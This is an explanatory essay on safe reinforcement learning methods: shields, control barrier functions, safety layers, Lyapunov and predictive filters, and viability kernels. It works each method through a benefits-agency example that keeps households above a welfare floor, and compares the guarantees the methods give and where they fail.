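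The designer also has to decide how the shield replaces an unsafe action. For a household with a total of 3, grants of 1 and 2 both satisfy the rule, and the original construction picks any safe action. Alternatively, the agent can rank its actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

### From the first experiments to the current assessment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested shields in two small grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the larger grid world, the only robot to find the best route was the one that gave its shield a ranking of three actions and was not penalized when the shield corrected it. Agents controlling the water tank found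 an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine obey the oxygen rule without changing the score. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to compute.

These were simulations in which the researchers could write down an adequate model. In their assessment in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues report that shielding has only recently moved from computer games to robotics and autonomous driving. They also note that a shield can sometimes hurt learning, because exploring unsafe states can help an agent to generalise. Because its guarantee covers only the model, a shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked "collision" still cannot ensure that a vision system correctly recognises an obstacle. (Shields also exist for environments that the system can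 only partly observe.)

The weakest assumption in the household model is that monthly need never exceeds 2 units. If the boiler breaks and need rises to 3, a household with nothing in reserve and 2 units on the way falls below zero, even though the shield worked as designed. The original construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the decision-maker, so the computation ignores whatever happens afterwards.

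Repairing the model by adding a need of 3 leaves no possible shield. The largest grant is 2, so an opponent who picks 3 every month will drain any reserve, which makes every state dangerous. A worst-case model cannot represent the fact that boilers rarely break twelve months in a row.

### Allowing a small risk

Probabilistic shields replace the hostile opponent with a Markov decision process that gives each outcome a probability. Suppose the household normally needs 1 unit a month, but each month has an independent 10% chance of needing 2. The table shows the chance that its reserve falls below zero within a year after each possible grant, if the agency makes the safest choice in every later month.

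| Reserve plus grant on its way | Grant 0 | Grant 1 | Grant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For example, a household with a total of 2 that gets a grant of 1 has a 10% chance of dropping to 1. From there, it has a 10% chance of falling below zero before further help arrives, so its overall risk is 1%. With a grant of 0, a normal month leaves it with 1 and a bad month leaves it with 0, so its overall risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%.

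The designer can set an absolute threshold ε and permit any action whose risk is at most ε. With ε = 5%, the agency may grant 1 unit to a household with a total of 2, whereas the worst-case shield required 2. For a household with a total of 1, no grant meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback, such as requiring the safest grant available.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold to avoid ending up with no permitted action. Their shield permits an action a if

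δ × risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This makes sense for a robot in a crowded corridor, where every move carries some risk, but it would treat households strangely. A household with a total of 1 could get a grant of 1, since 19% is less than twice 10%. A household with a total of 2 could not, because its safest grant carries no risk and twice zero is still zero. The rule would thus accept nine extra percentage points of risk for a household already in trouble and refuse a single point for a safer one.

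Both thresholds cover only a limited number of steps ahead, because over an unlimited period the probability of failure often approaches one whatever the agent does, and errors in the model accumulate. Jansen and colleagues used a ten-step horizon in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the player must avoid ghosts in a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because ten steps were too few to prevent the ghosts from surrounding the player. Similarly, a shield with a one-year horizon would fail to protect a household from debts that take two years to become unpayable.

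Allowing some risk can also improve learning. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a delivery drone off course at each step. Shields with thresholds of 3% and 5% led to faster learning and higher rewards than no shield or a shield that allowed no risk. Lower thresholds produced fewer collisions.

### Why small risks add up

A 5% threshold on each action does not keep the overall risk below 5%. Suppose the household starts with a total of 2. The allocator grants 1 unit whenever the shield permits it, and the shield requires a grant of 2 whenever the total drops to 1. Every choice passes the check or follows the fallback, yet the chance that the reserve goes below zero within a year is 9.7%. This happens because the risk at each step is calculated on the assumption that the agency will be as careful as possible from then on, but the allocator goes back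 to granting 1 unit as soon as the shield permits it.

A better shield could keep track of the risk already taken, but even that shield can't do everything a worst-case shield does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are situations in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some policy that already meets it.

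The proof uses a five-state model, which can be restated in welfare terms. A household's rent has a 50% chance of rising. In either case, the agency can then pay a grant, which keeps the household safe, or withhold it, which always pushes the household below the floor. The limit on the overall risk is 50%. One allocator withholds the grant only if the rent rises, and a second withholds it only if the rent stays the same. Both comply with the limit. A third always withholds the grant and exceeds the limit. If the rent rises and the allocator proposes to withhold the grant, the shield cannot distinguish the first allocator from the third, because they differ only in what they would have done had the rent stayed the same. If the shield blocks the proposal, it interferes with the first allocator, which complies. If it allows the proposal, it must block withholding when the rent stays the same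 in order to stop the third allocator, and so it interferes with the second, which also complies.

Heck and colleagues offer two simple compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about what the policy would have done in other circumstances. It enforces the limit, but in their tests it permitted only the actions a worst-case shield would. An optimistic shield assumes the best and adds up the extra risk actually taken, weighting each choice by the probability of the events that led to it. With a 5% limit, and a household with a total of 2 and a run of normal months, it would let the allocator make six reduced grants in a row, then block the seventh. The optimistic shield never interferes with a compliant policy, but it does not guarantee that the overall risk stays under the limit.

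They also construct shields that enforce the limit and become more permissive as they collect records of what the agent proposes. These shields must update only between episodes, because updating after every step can allow unsafe policies. For a benefits agency, this would mean keeping the shield unchanged for a whole planning period. The agency also has to justify the limit itself, because a 5% risk for each of 1,000 households means about 50 may fall.

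All these calculations depend on the 10% figure, which the agency would have to estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by building the shield on a robust Markov decision process, in which transition probabilities can lie anywhere within a range learned from data. Suppose the agency has records of 200 household-months, with double need in 20 of them. A standard 95% interval runs from about 6% to 14%. Using 14% in the shield would raise the calculated risk of the safest grant to a household with a total of 1 from 10% to 14%. As more data narrows the range, the shield can permit more actions. The paper proves that, with high confidence, such a shield is safe in the true process, but this guarantee would not cover households if a sudden rise in energy prices changed the process.

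### Limiting how fast things change

A floor of 40 allows a household's welfare to fall from 85 to 42 in a single month. The household may have signed a lease or taken on debts that it can't unwind so quickly. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend shields to rules about rates of change. Their main examples are vehicles, for which sudden braking can be as harmful as a collision. With steps of one month, the first two rates are:

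- First order: wₜ − wₜ₋₁, the change since last month.
- Second order: wₜ − 2wₜ₋₁ + wₜ₋₂, the change in that change.

A first-order rule that welfare may fall by at most 10 points a month would spread the drop from 85 to 42 over at least five months. A second-order rule would limit swings, such as scores that alternate between 60 and 50. These scores never change by more than 10 points a month, but their second-order rate alternates between 20 and −20.

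A shield for such a rule has to remember past states. Cano and colleagues prove that storing the latest k states is always enough for a rule of order k, and that some rules require all k. In the worst case, computing time grows as |S|ᵏ⁺¹ × |A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For a welfare score from 0 to 100, that means about 10,000 combinations per action for a first-order rule, a million for second order and 100 million for third order. To reduce the work, they solve the rule on levels first, then the rule on first-order changes, and so on. At each stage they discard any history from which the previous stage's rule can't be guaranteed. In one simulated driving task, this removed about 90% of the histories and cut the computing time from 48 to 19 seconds.

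The effect on the household depends on which quantity the rule limits. If the reserve may fall by at most 1 unit a month, at least 1 unit must arrive every month in case the household needs 2, so the agency would have to pay grants even to a household with years of savings. Limiting the fall in the grant to 1 unit a month costs less and still gives people time to adjust. This rule adds the condition g ≥ p − 1, which needs no extra memory because p is already part of the state.

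A limit on increases would be dangerous. Suppose grants may not rise by more than 1 unit a month either, and a household has a reserve of 2 with no grant on the way. Under the floor alone, the agency could save the household with a grant of 2. With the limit on increases, it can grant only 1, and two bad months in a row will take the reserve to 0 and then to −1. The fixed-point computation marks this state as dangerous in its second round. A rate limit meant to protect households should therefore apply only to cuts, so that it never delays help.

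### From one household to many

The household model has 15 states apart from failure. Two households together have 15² = 225 states, eight have about 2.6 billion, and ten have about 577 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, which is enough for a large game but only for about eight of these very simple households. If all households follow the same model, the program needs to record only how many are in each state, which reduces the number of states for ten households to about two million. A hundred households would still have about 3 × 10¹⁷.

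Much larger problems become manageable if the designer can split them up. Jansen and colleagues first dropped everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots the *Pac-Man* player had already eaten, which reduced one model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They then computed the risk from each ghost separately, by solving many models of about a million states each, and combined the results. The largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

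An agency could similarly give every household its own shield, as long as a grant to one never prevents a grant to another. With 100 households, the agency must be able to pay 200 units a month, because all of them might need the maximum grant at once. If each has a 10% chance of double need, their total need averages only 110 units, and an allocator that makes the smallest permitted grants would spend about that much in a typical month.

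With only 150 units a month, the separate shields can require more money than the agency has. A joint shield computed against the worst case would not help, because if every household has the higher need every month, total reserves fall by at least 50 units a month until some household drops below zero. A probabilistic shield might allow the smaller budget, since needs would exceed it only if more than 50 of the 100 households had double need in the same month. This will almost never happen if their needs are independent, but a cold winter can raise everyone's heating bill at once.

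## Filtering actions when welfare is a continuous quantity

A shield looks up its answer in a table that lists every combination of household states, so the table soon becomes too large. When welfare is a number on a continuous scale, a designer can often replace the table with inequalities. A hundred households then need a hundred inequalities, plus one for the budget.

A control barrier function supplies these inequalities. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes their use in walking robots, cars and Segways, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to an F-16 jet.

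### How fast a margin may shrink

The designer starts with a function h that is zero or positive when the rule holds and negative when it doesn't. For a welfare floor of 40, the obvious choice is h = w − 40, the household's margin above the floor. The filter is meant to stop h from becoming negative.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays inside its safe set exactly when h is not falling at any point where h = 0. A filter that enforced only this condition would ignore a household until it reached the floor, then have to halt the decline at once. Forbidding h to fall anywhere would be far too strict, since a household at 85 could never drop to 84. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between these extremes:

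ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The smaller the margin h, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The function h is a control barrier function if every state has an available action that satisfies this inequality.

The simplest version multiplies h by a constant, also written α. If the margin shrinks as fast as this rule allows, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), a curve that approaches zero without crossing it. Any slower decline stays above the curve. For an agency that decides once a month, the equivalent rule is:

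h next month ≥ (1 − α) × h this month

With α between 0 and 1, the right-hand side can't be negative while the household is above its floor, so next month's margin can't be negative. In continuous time any positive α works, because the filter can correct the decline at every instant. A monthly filter with α above 1 can let a household fall below its floor between decisions.

The condition also covers people already below the floor. The temporal-logic rule "always at least 40" gave an agency no reason to help them. Under this condition, when h is negative, −αh is positive, so the margin has to rise. With α = 0.5, the agency must close half the remaining gap every month.

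### The nearest permitted grant

Many actions may satisfy the barrier condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. Ames and colleagues assume that the action enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes each barrier condition a linear inequality in the action u. The filter then solves a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance subject to linear inequalities:

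minimise ½‖u − u_task‖²  subject to  ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Suppose an agency has 4 units of grant a month to divide between Ana and Ben. Ana's welfare is 4 units above her floor and falls by 1 unit a month without help. Ben's is 1 unit above his floor and falls by 2. Each unit of grant raises the recipient's welfare by 1 unit, and α is 0.5. The optimiser proposes giving all 4 units to Ana, written (4, 0), because her gains have more weight in its score.

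1. **Predict the result.** Ana's margin would rise to 4 − 1 + 4 = 7, and Ben's would fall to 1 − 2 + 0 = −1.
2. **Find the permitted decline.** Ana may lose at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 units this month, and Ben at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
3. **Convert this into minimum grants.** Ana would lose only 1 unit without help, so she needs no grant this month. Ben would lose 2, so he needs at least 1.5.
4. **Add the budget.** The two grants can't be negative, and together they can't exceed 4.
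5. **Find the nearest plan.** Ben's grant has to rise from 0 to 1.5, and the budget then leaves at most 2.5 for Ana. Giving Ben more would move both grants further from the proposal, so the filter returns (2.5, 1.5).

Ana's margin rises to 5.5 and Ben's falls to 0.5. If the optimiser proposes (4, 0) again the next month, the filter limits Ben's loss to 0.25 units and returns (2.25, 1.75). Ben's margin keeps halving while his grant approaches the 2 units he needs to keep his margin steady.

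α determines how early the filter acts. The last column shows the margin below which the filter requires some grant for Ben.

| α | Filtered plan (Ana, Ben) | Ben's margin next month | Filter starts to help Ben below a margin of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.1, 1.9) | 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | −1 | 1 |

A cautious filter with α = 0.1 leaves Ben room for an unexpected bill, but it also diverts money to him when he is 15 units above his floor and in no danger. With α = 1, the filter waits until the last month in which it can still prevent a breach, so any error in the model puts Ben below the floor. With α = 2, it waits too long to prevent a breach even if the model is correct.

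The plan nearest to the proposal isn't always the one that harms people least. Suppose the optimiser proposes 2 units each for Ana and a third person, Cem, while Ben again needs 1.5. The quadratic program takes 0.75 from each of them, even if Ana would spend the money on a holiday and Cem on heating. As long as both stay above their floors, the filter treats these losses as equal. A designer can weight the distances differently, but that requires a judgement about whose losses matter more.

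The filter also has to repair harm gradually. If Ben starts at −2, he needs a grant of 3 to cover his monthly loss and close half the gap, which brings him to −1. The following months bring him to −0.5 and −0.25, but he never reaches the floor. The agency can fix this by setting the barrier's line slightly above the floor. If the line were 1 unit above it, Ben would be back over the floor in two months.

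### When the margin is not enough

The example works because keeping Ana and Ben at their floors takes 3 units a month and the agency has 4. The filter can therefore find a permitted plan whenever both are above their floors. If the agency had only 2 units a month, no choice of α could guarantee this.

An agency can be limited by staff as well as money. Suppose Ben's 2 units a month come from home carers, who find other jobs if the agency cuts their hours. After a cut, the agency can increase his care by only 0.5 units a month. A cut to 1 unit would leave Ben's margin at zero next month, which a filter with α = 1 would accept. But the agency could then provide at most 1.5 units the month after, so Ben would fall half a unit below his floor.

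Ames and colleagues construct a barrier function for such cases from a known fallback. In their 2019 survey, h is the smallest margin that would ever occur if the system switched to the fallback now:

h(x) = smallest future margin under the fallback, starting from x

Ben's fallback is to rebuild his care as fast as possible until it reaches 2 units. A cut to 1.25 units leaves him with a margin of 0.25. Rebuilding to 1.75 the next month brings him exactly to his floor, and 2 units a month will then keep him there. Any deeper cut gives a negative h, so the filter rejects it. The method gives a valid barrier function under mild mathematical conditions, but with a poor fallback, the filter rejects actions that a better fallback would have made safe.

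Delay causes another problem. If grants take a month to arrive, this month's decision has no effect on next month's margin, and the barrier condition no longer contains the action at all. Robots face the same difficulty, because a motor's force changes speed first and position only later. Ames and colleagues solve it by applying a second barrier condition to the slack in the first. For Ben, the slack is:

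s = next month's margin − (1 − α) × this month's margin

Suppose Ben has a margin of 1 and a grant of 1.5 on its way. Next month's margin will be 0.5, so with α = 0.5 the slack is zero. To keep the slack from becoming negative, the agency must now approve at least 1.75 units for the month after. If no grant were on its way, the slack would be −1.5 and the guarantee wouldn't apply, because any new grant would arrive too late.

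Each further step of delay adds another condition of this kind. Limits on the size of the action can make it impossible to satisfy all the conditions at once, and the 2016 paper left open how to design barrier functions for systems with both delay and action limits. The fallback construction can avoid this problem if the designer can predict the whole path back to safety.

### Learning the effect of an action from records

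Barrier functions need equations for how actions change welfare. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, instead learn these effects from recorded data. Their safety layer is a final calculation, attached to a learned policy, that corrects each action before it takes effect. They designed it for systems such as data-centre cooling, where a temperature must stay below a limit even while the policy is learning.

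The layer predicts each limited quantity one step ahead:

next value ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the current value, a is the action, and g(s) is a list of numbers that estimates how strongly each part of the action affects the quantity in state s. A small neural network learns g from records of single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. If the predicted value exceeds the limit C, the layer makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

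λ = max(0, (g · a + c − C) / (g · g))  and  corrected action = a − λg

The formula takes only a few arithmetic operations, so it adds almost no time to each decision. It assumes that at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for a robot among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

The assumption fails in the example with Ana and Ben. The limited quantity is Ben's shortfall, which is −1 while he is 1 unit above his floor and must not exceed 0. The published model has no term for changes that occur without an action, so it would predict that Ben stays at −1 with no grant. This may suit a simulated ball that stops when its velocity is zero, but the agency would have to add Ben's monthly loss of 2, which makes the predicted shortfall 1 for the proposal (4, 0). Each unit for Ben reduces the shortfall by 1, so g is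 (0, −1) and λ is 1. The corrected action, (4, 1), keeps Ben at his floor but requires 5 units when the budget is 4. Two constraints now matter at once, so the agency needs the full quadratic program, which returns (3, 1).

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The layer prevented every violation in all ten runs of each task, while policies trained with a penalty near the walls kept breaking the rule. The researchers set the limits a short distance from the walls, so the layer began to correct the action before a collision was close.

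These results aren't a guarantee, because the correction is exact only for the learned model. If a unit of grant raises Ben's welfare by 0.8 instead of the predicted 1, the plan (3, 1) leaves his welfare at −0.2. A designer who could prove that the prediction is never wrong by more than 0.2 could leave a margin of 0.2. But the bound would have to hold in every state the allocator might reach, including states missing from the records.

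A more accurate model doesn't always produce a safer filter. Dalal and colleagues compared a model trained on episodes in which the simulated agent repeated a single random action with one trained on a new random action at every step. The first model predicted better, but its safety layer performed worse, so varied data mattered more to the safety layer than a low average error. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about learned models in general, which may keep everything needed to predict rewards but lose a fact needed to choose a safe action.

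A benefits agency would struggle to collect varied data. The simulated agents acted at random until they hit a wall, then started a new episode. An agency can't randomly withdraw people's care to learn what happens. Its existing records reflect caseworkers' choices, and caseworkers rarely cut support for the people they thought would suffer most.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be unattainable when actions have long-term effects, and they restrict the method to physical systems that respond within one or a few steps. A one-step model would allow the cut to Ben's care in the previous example, because he would still be at his floor the following month.

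### Limiting the expected total

Lyapunov methods take longer-term effects into account, but they provide a different guarantee. In control theory, a Lyapunov function measures a quantity, such as energy, that a stable system loses over time. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) adapts the idea to constrained Markov decision processes, in which a policy must keep an expected total cost below a limit d₀.

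Their function L(x) acts as an allowance for the cost that may still follow from state x. It starts at no more than d₀, and a policy is acceptable if in every state:

cost now + expected allowance in the next state ≤ allowance now

Any cost the policy incurs therefore has to come out of its allowance. Adding up these inequalities over the whole period shows that the expected total cost is at most the initial allowance, which is at most d₀. This turns a limit on the whole period into a separate check in each state.

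Constructing L requires a baseline policy that already meets the limit. Suppose an agency allows an expected total of 6 household-months below the floor over a year, and its current policy produces 3.6. One version of the method spreads the unused 2.4 evenly over twelve months. In any month, a new policy may then choose actions that raise the expected remaining total by up to 0.2 over the current policy's. The agency can repeat the calculation with the new policy as its baseline.

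Chow and colleagues prove that, with a known model, every policy their Lyapunov method produces meets the limit on expected costs if the initial policy does. The more common Lagrangian method applies an adjustable penalty to violations and offers little assurance before training ends. For large problems, Chow and colleagues replace the exact calculations with neural networks, and the guarantee then depends on how small the approximation errors are. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends their method to continuous actions and still limits expected costs.

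One of their experiments shows how much harm such a limit can permit. An agent crosses a grid of 625 squares, some containing obstacles that it can pass through but should avoid. With d₀ = 5, a policy counts as safe even if the agent passes through five obstacles on average. In the welfare example, a policy could leave Ben below his floor for half the year and still meet the limit of 6 household-months.

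Chow and colleagues argue that in applications such as resource allocation it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than for individual states. This is reasonable for losses that people can recover from and later savings can offset, such as fuel use. It is a poor fit for a welfare floor, since six months without enough food harms a person even if everyone else eats well.

Giving each person a separate cost function would prevent the agency from trading Ben's hardship against Ana's comfort. Setting each limit to zero would also require a baseline policy that never lets anyone fall below the floor, because an expected total of zero is possible only if breaches have no chance of happening. With no allowance for breaches, the Lyapunov check would accept only actions after which that baseline could still protect everyone. A filter with a known fallback applies the same test.

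### Checking a whole plan

A predictive safety filter looks several steps ahead at each decision. Wabersich and Zeilinger developed the approach in papers including *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). In outline, the filter works as follows:

1. It treats the proposed action as the start of a plan.
2. It searches for later actions that keep the system within its limits for a fixed number of steps and finish in a state that a known policy can keep safe.
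3. If it finds such a plan, it lets the proposed action through. Otherwise it returns the nearest action from which a safe plan exists.

Only the first action takes effect, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the model is correct, the rest of the old plan is still available, so the filter always has a safe option.

In the example with Ben's carers, the proposal (4, 0) fails because no later plan can rebuild his care in time. The nearest acceptable action is (2.75, 1.25). The plan then raises Ben's care to 1.75 and finally to 2, which the agency can sustain indefinitely. Here the search finds the same limit as the fallback barrier function. The search can do better when the best response depends on circumstances, for example by rebuilding care early because many carers will be away in August.

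Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small departures from the model can make such a filter fail. Suppose Ben's margin is down to 0.25 when an unexpected bill reduces it by 0.5. He is now below his floor, so no plan satisfies the constraints and the original filter cannot return an action. Their remedy is a second optimisation problem that permits violations but penalises them, always has a solution, and guides the system back to states where the original filter works. For Ben, this could mean raising his care by the full 0.5 units each month, which would bring him back above his floor in three months. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses the related problem of filtering with a learned model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

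Reachability-based filters do most of their work in advance. For every state, they compute the lowest future margin that the agency could guarantee by acting as well as possible against the worst disturbances the model allows:

V(x) = the smaller of the current margin and max over u, min over d, of V(next state)

This resembles the backward computation of a shield, but it produces a number instead of a safe or unsafe label. If Ben has a margin of 0.25 and receives 1 unit of care, the agency can raise his care to 1.5 units next month, which leaves his margin at −0.25. It can then restore the full 2 units and stop the decline. V is therefore −0.25, which means the agency can no longer avoid a breach of 0.25.

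The states where V is zero or positive form the largest invariant set, so the filter never intervenes sooner than necessary. But V takes a lot of computation, and Ames and colleagues present barrier functions partly as a way to avoid calculating reachable sets. Ben's state has two continuous variables, his margin and his current level of care. Three people like him would have six variables, which is about the practical limit.

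| Method | Model needed | Guarantee | Computation | If an action affects welfare after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Equations for how actions change each margin | Each person stays above the floor if h is valid and the model is correct | A small quadratic program at each decision, but a valid h can be hard to find | The basic condition fails, so the designer must build the delay into h |
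| Safety layer | A one-step model learned from varied records | None, unless the designer can bound the model's error | A few arithmetic operations at each decision | It can approve an action whose harm appears after the next step |
| Lyapunov method | Transition probabilities, or training data, and a baseline policy that meets the limit | The expected total cost stays within the limit, if the calculations are exact | A small linear program for each state, repeated during training | It counts later harm within the planning period, but only as part of the expected total |
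| Predictive safety filter | Equations for the whole planning period and a final state that is safe to maintain | Each person stays above the floor at all later steps if the model is correct | A search for a complete plan at each decision | It works if the plan and its final state account for the delay |
| Reachability-based filter | Equations and a range for every disturbance | Each person stays above the floor for every disturbance in the range | Heavy computation in advance, then a quick check at each decision | It works if the state includes help already on its way, which adds variables |

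A benefits agency cannot use the safety layer because its help arrives after a delay, or an ordinary Lyapunov limit because it needs to protect each person. A predictive filter is the most natural choice where help takes months to arrive, because the designer can include the delays in the plan. The agency would still need a credible model of how people's welfare changes over those months.

### A floor under an investor's wealth

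Researchers have rarely applied barrier functions to economic problems. van Wijk (2023) wrote in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* that nobody had yet attempted it, and simulated three cases. In two of them, a firm tries to maximise its profit from advertising while limiting its market share to comply with monopoly rules. The third sets a minimum on an investor's wealth, and is the closest of the three to a welfare floor.

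The investor starts with $550,000 and must never have less than $500,000. An optimal investment rule proposes how much to put into a risky asset with an expected return of 16% a year, and the rest goes into a bank account that pays 2%. The filter reduces the risky investment when wealth gets close to the minimum. The simulation covers 40 years. After 15 years, the investor makes a large purchase that leaves wealth only 10% above the minimum.

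Random returns require a stricter barrier condition. Many papers had relied on a simpler one that supposedly kept a system safe with probability 1, until So, Clark and Fan showed in December 2023 that the proof was wrong. van Wijk uses their corrected version:

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h² α(h)

Here μ is the expected rate of change of h, and σ measures how strongly random events affect it. As h approaches zero, the term σ²/h grows without limit unless σ also shrinks. The investor can satisfy the condition by moving money from the risky asset to the bank, which removes the randomness.

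In 1,000 simulated runs, wealth stayed above the minimum in 99.978% of time steps, each a tenth of a year long. It fell below the minimum in about 88 of the 400,000 steps. Van Wijk attributes these breaches to investors who started too close to the minimum or withdrew too much, and notes that the filter sometimes couldn't find any investment that met the condition. Van Wijk doesn't report how many of the 1,000 runs included a breach, or how often breaches would have happened without the filter.

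The advertising simulations show more clearly how caution reduces profits. With a cap of 40% and a permissive α, the firm's market share settled around 36% and never exceeded the cap in 1,000 runs. A stricter α kept the share around 32.5% but lowered profits.

None of this tests whether a filter can protect people's welfare. The simulated investor has one quantity to protect, knows it exactly, and faces risks that follow the same equations the filter uses. Nobody else competes for the money. Van Wijk also defines safety using h = x² − 500², where x is wealth in thousands of dollars, so an investor who is $600,000 in debt counts as safe.

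The breaches occurred in the circumstances that matter most for a welfare floor. Many people who depend on benefits live close to the minimum, face large, sudden expenses, and can't sell their risks as an investor can. If illness or a rent increase can still hit a household at its floor, σ stays positive as h approaches zero, and the corrected condition would require unlimited help. An agency could then only limit the probability of a breach.

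## Finding a floor that an economy or health system can sustain

The filters described so far take the floor as given, and they fail if the available resources cannot sustain it. An agency therefore has to work out which floors it can maintain before it promises one. Economists who study natural resources have worked on this problem for whole societies, where the people at risk include future generations.

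### The viability kernel

A filter can enforce a floor only from a state in which the floor can be kept up indefinitely. In the viability theory of the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, the set of all such states is the viability kernel:

kernel = {x₀ : some sequence of decisions, starting from x₀, meets every constraint at every time t ≥ 0}

Martinet (2007), in *Maximizing minimal rights for sustainability*, explains that from any state outside the kernel, every sequence of decisions eventually breaks a constraint, even if the state meets all of them today. Bonneuil and Boucekkine (2009) apply the idea to the Ramsey model, a standard model of economic growth, with a minimum level of consumption.

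The kernel resembles a shield's winning region, but the basic version assumes that the decision-maker knows exactly how the system will respond. The household with a reserve of 1 unit and no grant on its way is in the kernel if it will certainly need 1 unit every month, because a grant approved now arrives just in time. If a shield must allow for a need of 2 units in a month, the same household is outside its winning region.

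### Living off a resource that runs out

Martinet and Doyen (2007), in *Sustainability of an economy with an exhaustible resource*, study an economy that has to guarantee a minimum level of consumption forever while it uses up something like oil. The economy has a stock of capital k (machines and buildings) and a stock of the resource x. It extracts the resource at a rate r, combines it with capital to produce output, and divides the output between consumption c and investment:

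k̇ = k^α r^β − c  and  ẋ = −r

The exponents α and β measure how strongly output depends on capital and on the resource. At every moment, consumption must be at least c_min and the remaining stock at least x_min. Extraction has to dwindle towards zero because the stock is finite, so the economy must build up capital fast enough to compensate. If α is greater than β, the highest floor it can sustain from initial stocks k₀ and x₀ is:

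c⁺ = (1 − β) × [(x₀ − x_min)(α − β)]^(β/(1−β)) × k₀^((α−β)/(1−β))

*Defining sustainability objectives* (Martinet, 2009) points out that when x_min = 0, this is the result the economist Robert Solow published in 1974.

Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.25, k₀ = 8 and x₀ = 32, and the economy may use up the whole resource. The formula gives 0.75 × 8^(1/3) × 8^(1/3) = 3. To sustain this, the economy produces 4 units a year, consumes 3 and invests 1, so capital after t years is 8 + t. Keeping output at 4 then requires extraction of 256/(8 + t)² a year. Total extraction over all future time is 256/8 = 32, which equals the initial stock.

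| Year | Capital | Resource left | Extraction per year | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 32 | 8 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 56 | 64 | 4 | 0.06 | 3 |

Capital times the remaining resource is 256 in every row. For these exponents, the kernel for a floor of 3 is the set of states where k × x is at least 256. The margin k × x − 256 could serve as the function h in a control barrier function.

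If the first generation consumes 3.5 units a year and keeps output at 4, after eight years it leaves 12 units of capital and about 10.7 of the resource. Their product is 128, and the highest sustainable floor has dropped to about 2.4. Some later generation must therefore consume less than 3, although nobody has done so yet.

The society can also protect part of the resource. Preserving half lowers the highest sustainable floor from 3 to about 2.4, and preserving seven eighths lowers it to 1.5. Martinet treats each achievable pair of c_min and x_min as a set of minimal rights for all generations. A society first works out which pairs it can sustain, a factual matter if the model is right, and then chooses among them according to its values.

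Martinet notes that if the floor is set as high as possible, only one path satisfies the constraints, so there is nothing left to optimise and any mistake breaks the guarantee. A floor of 1.5 requires k × x to be only 32, which would leave this economy many possible paths and a wide margin for error. Martinet and Doyen stress that inside the kernel, consumption can rise and fall over time as long as it stays above the floor.

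The model does not protect individuals, because it represents each generation by a single person. If half of a generation consumed 5 units each and the other half 1, the average would still be 3. Guaranteeing a floor for every person would require a separate constraint for each, as in the earlier example with Ana and Ben.

### When people need more than the highest sustainable floor

The highest sustainable floor depends on what a society has, and may be lower than what people need to live. If subsistence in the example takes 3.2 units, the starting state is outside the kernel for that floor. The society can either promise a lower floor or accept a period below subsistence and try to keep that period short.

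Martinet describes measuring that period either as the time until the economy reaches the floor for good or as the "time of crisis", the total time during which any constraint fails. *Defining viable recovery paths toward sustainable fisheries* (Martinet, Thebaud and Doyen, 2007) applies the second measure to the langoustine fishery in the Bay of Biscay. Its constraints include a guaranteed profit per vessel and a minimum fleet size, so they protect livelihoods as well as the catch. The study compares the resulting recovery path with the fishery's actual history and with two alternatives, open access and economically optimal harvesting. The comparison is retrospective, so it does not test the method in practice.

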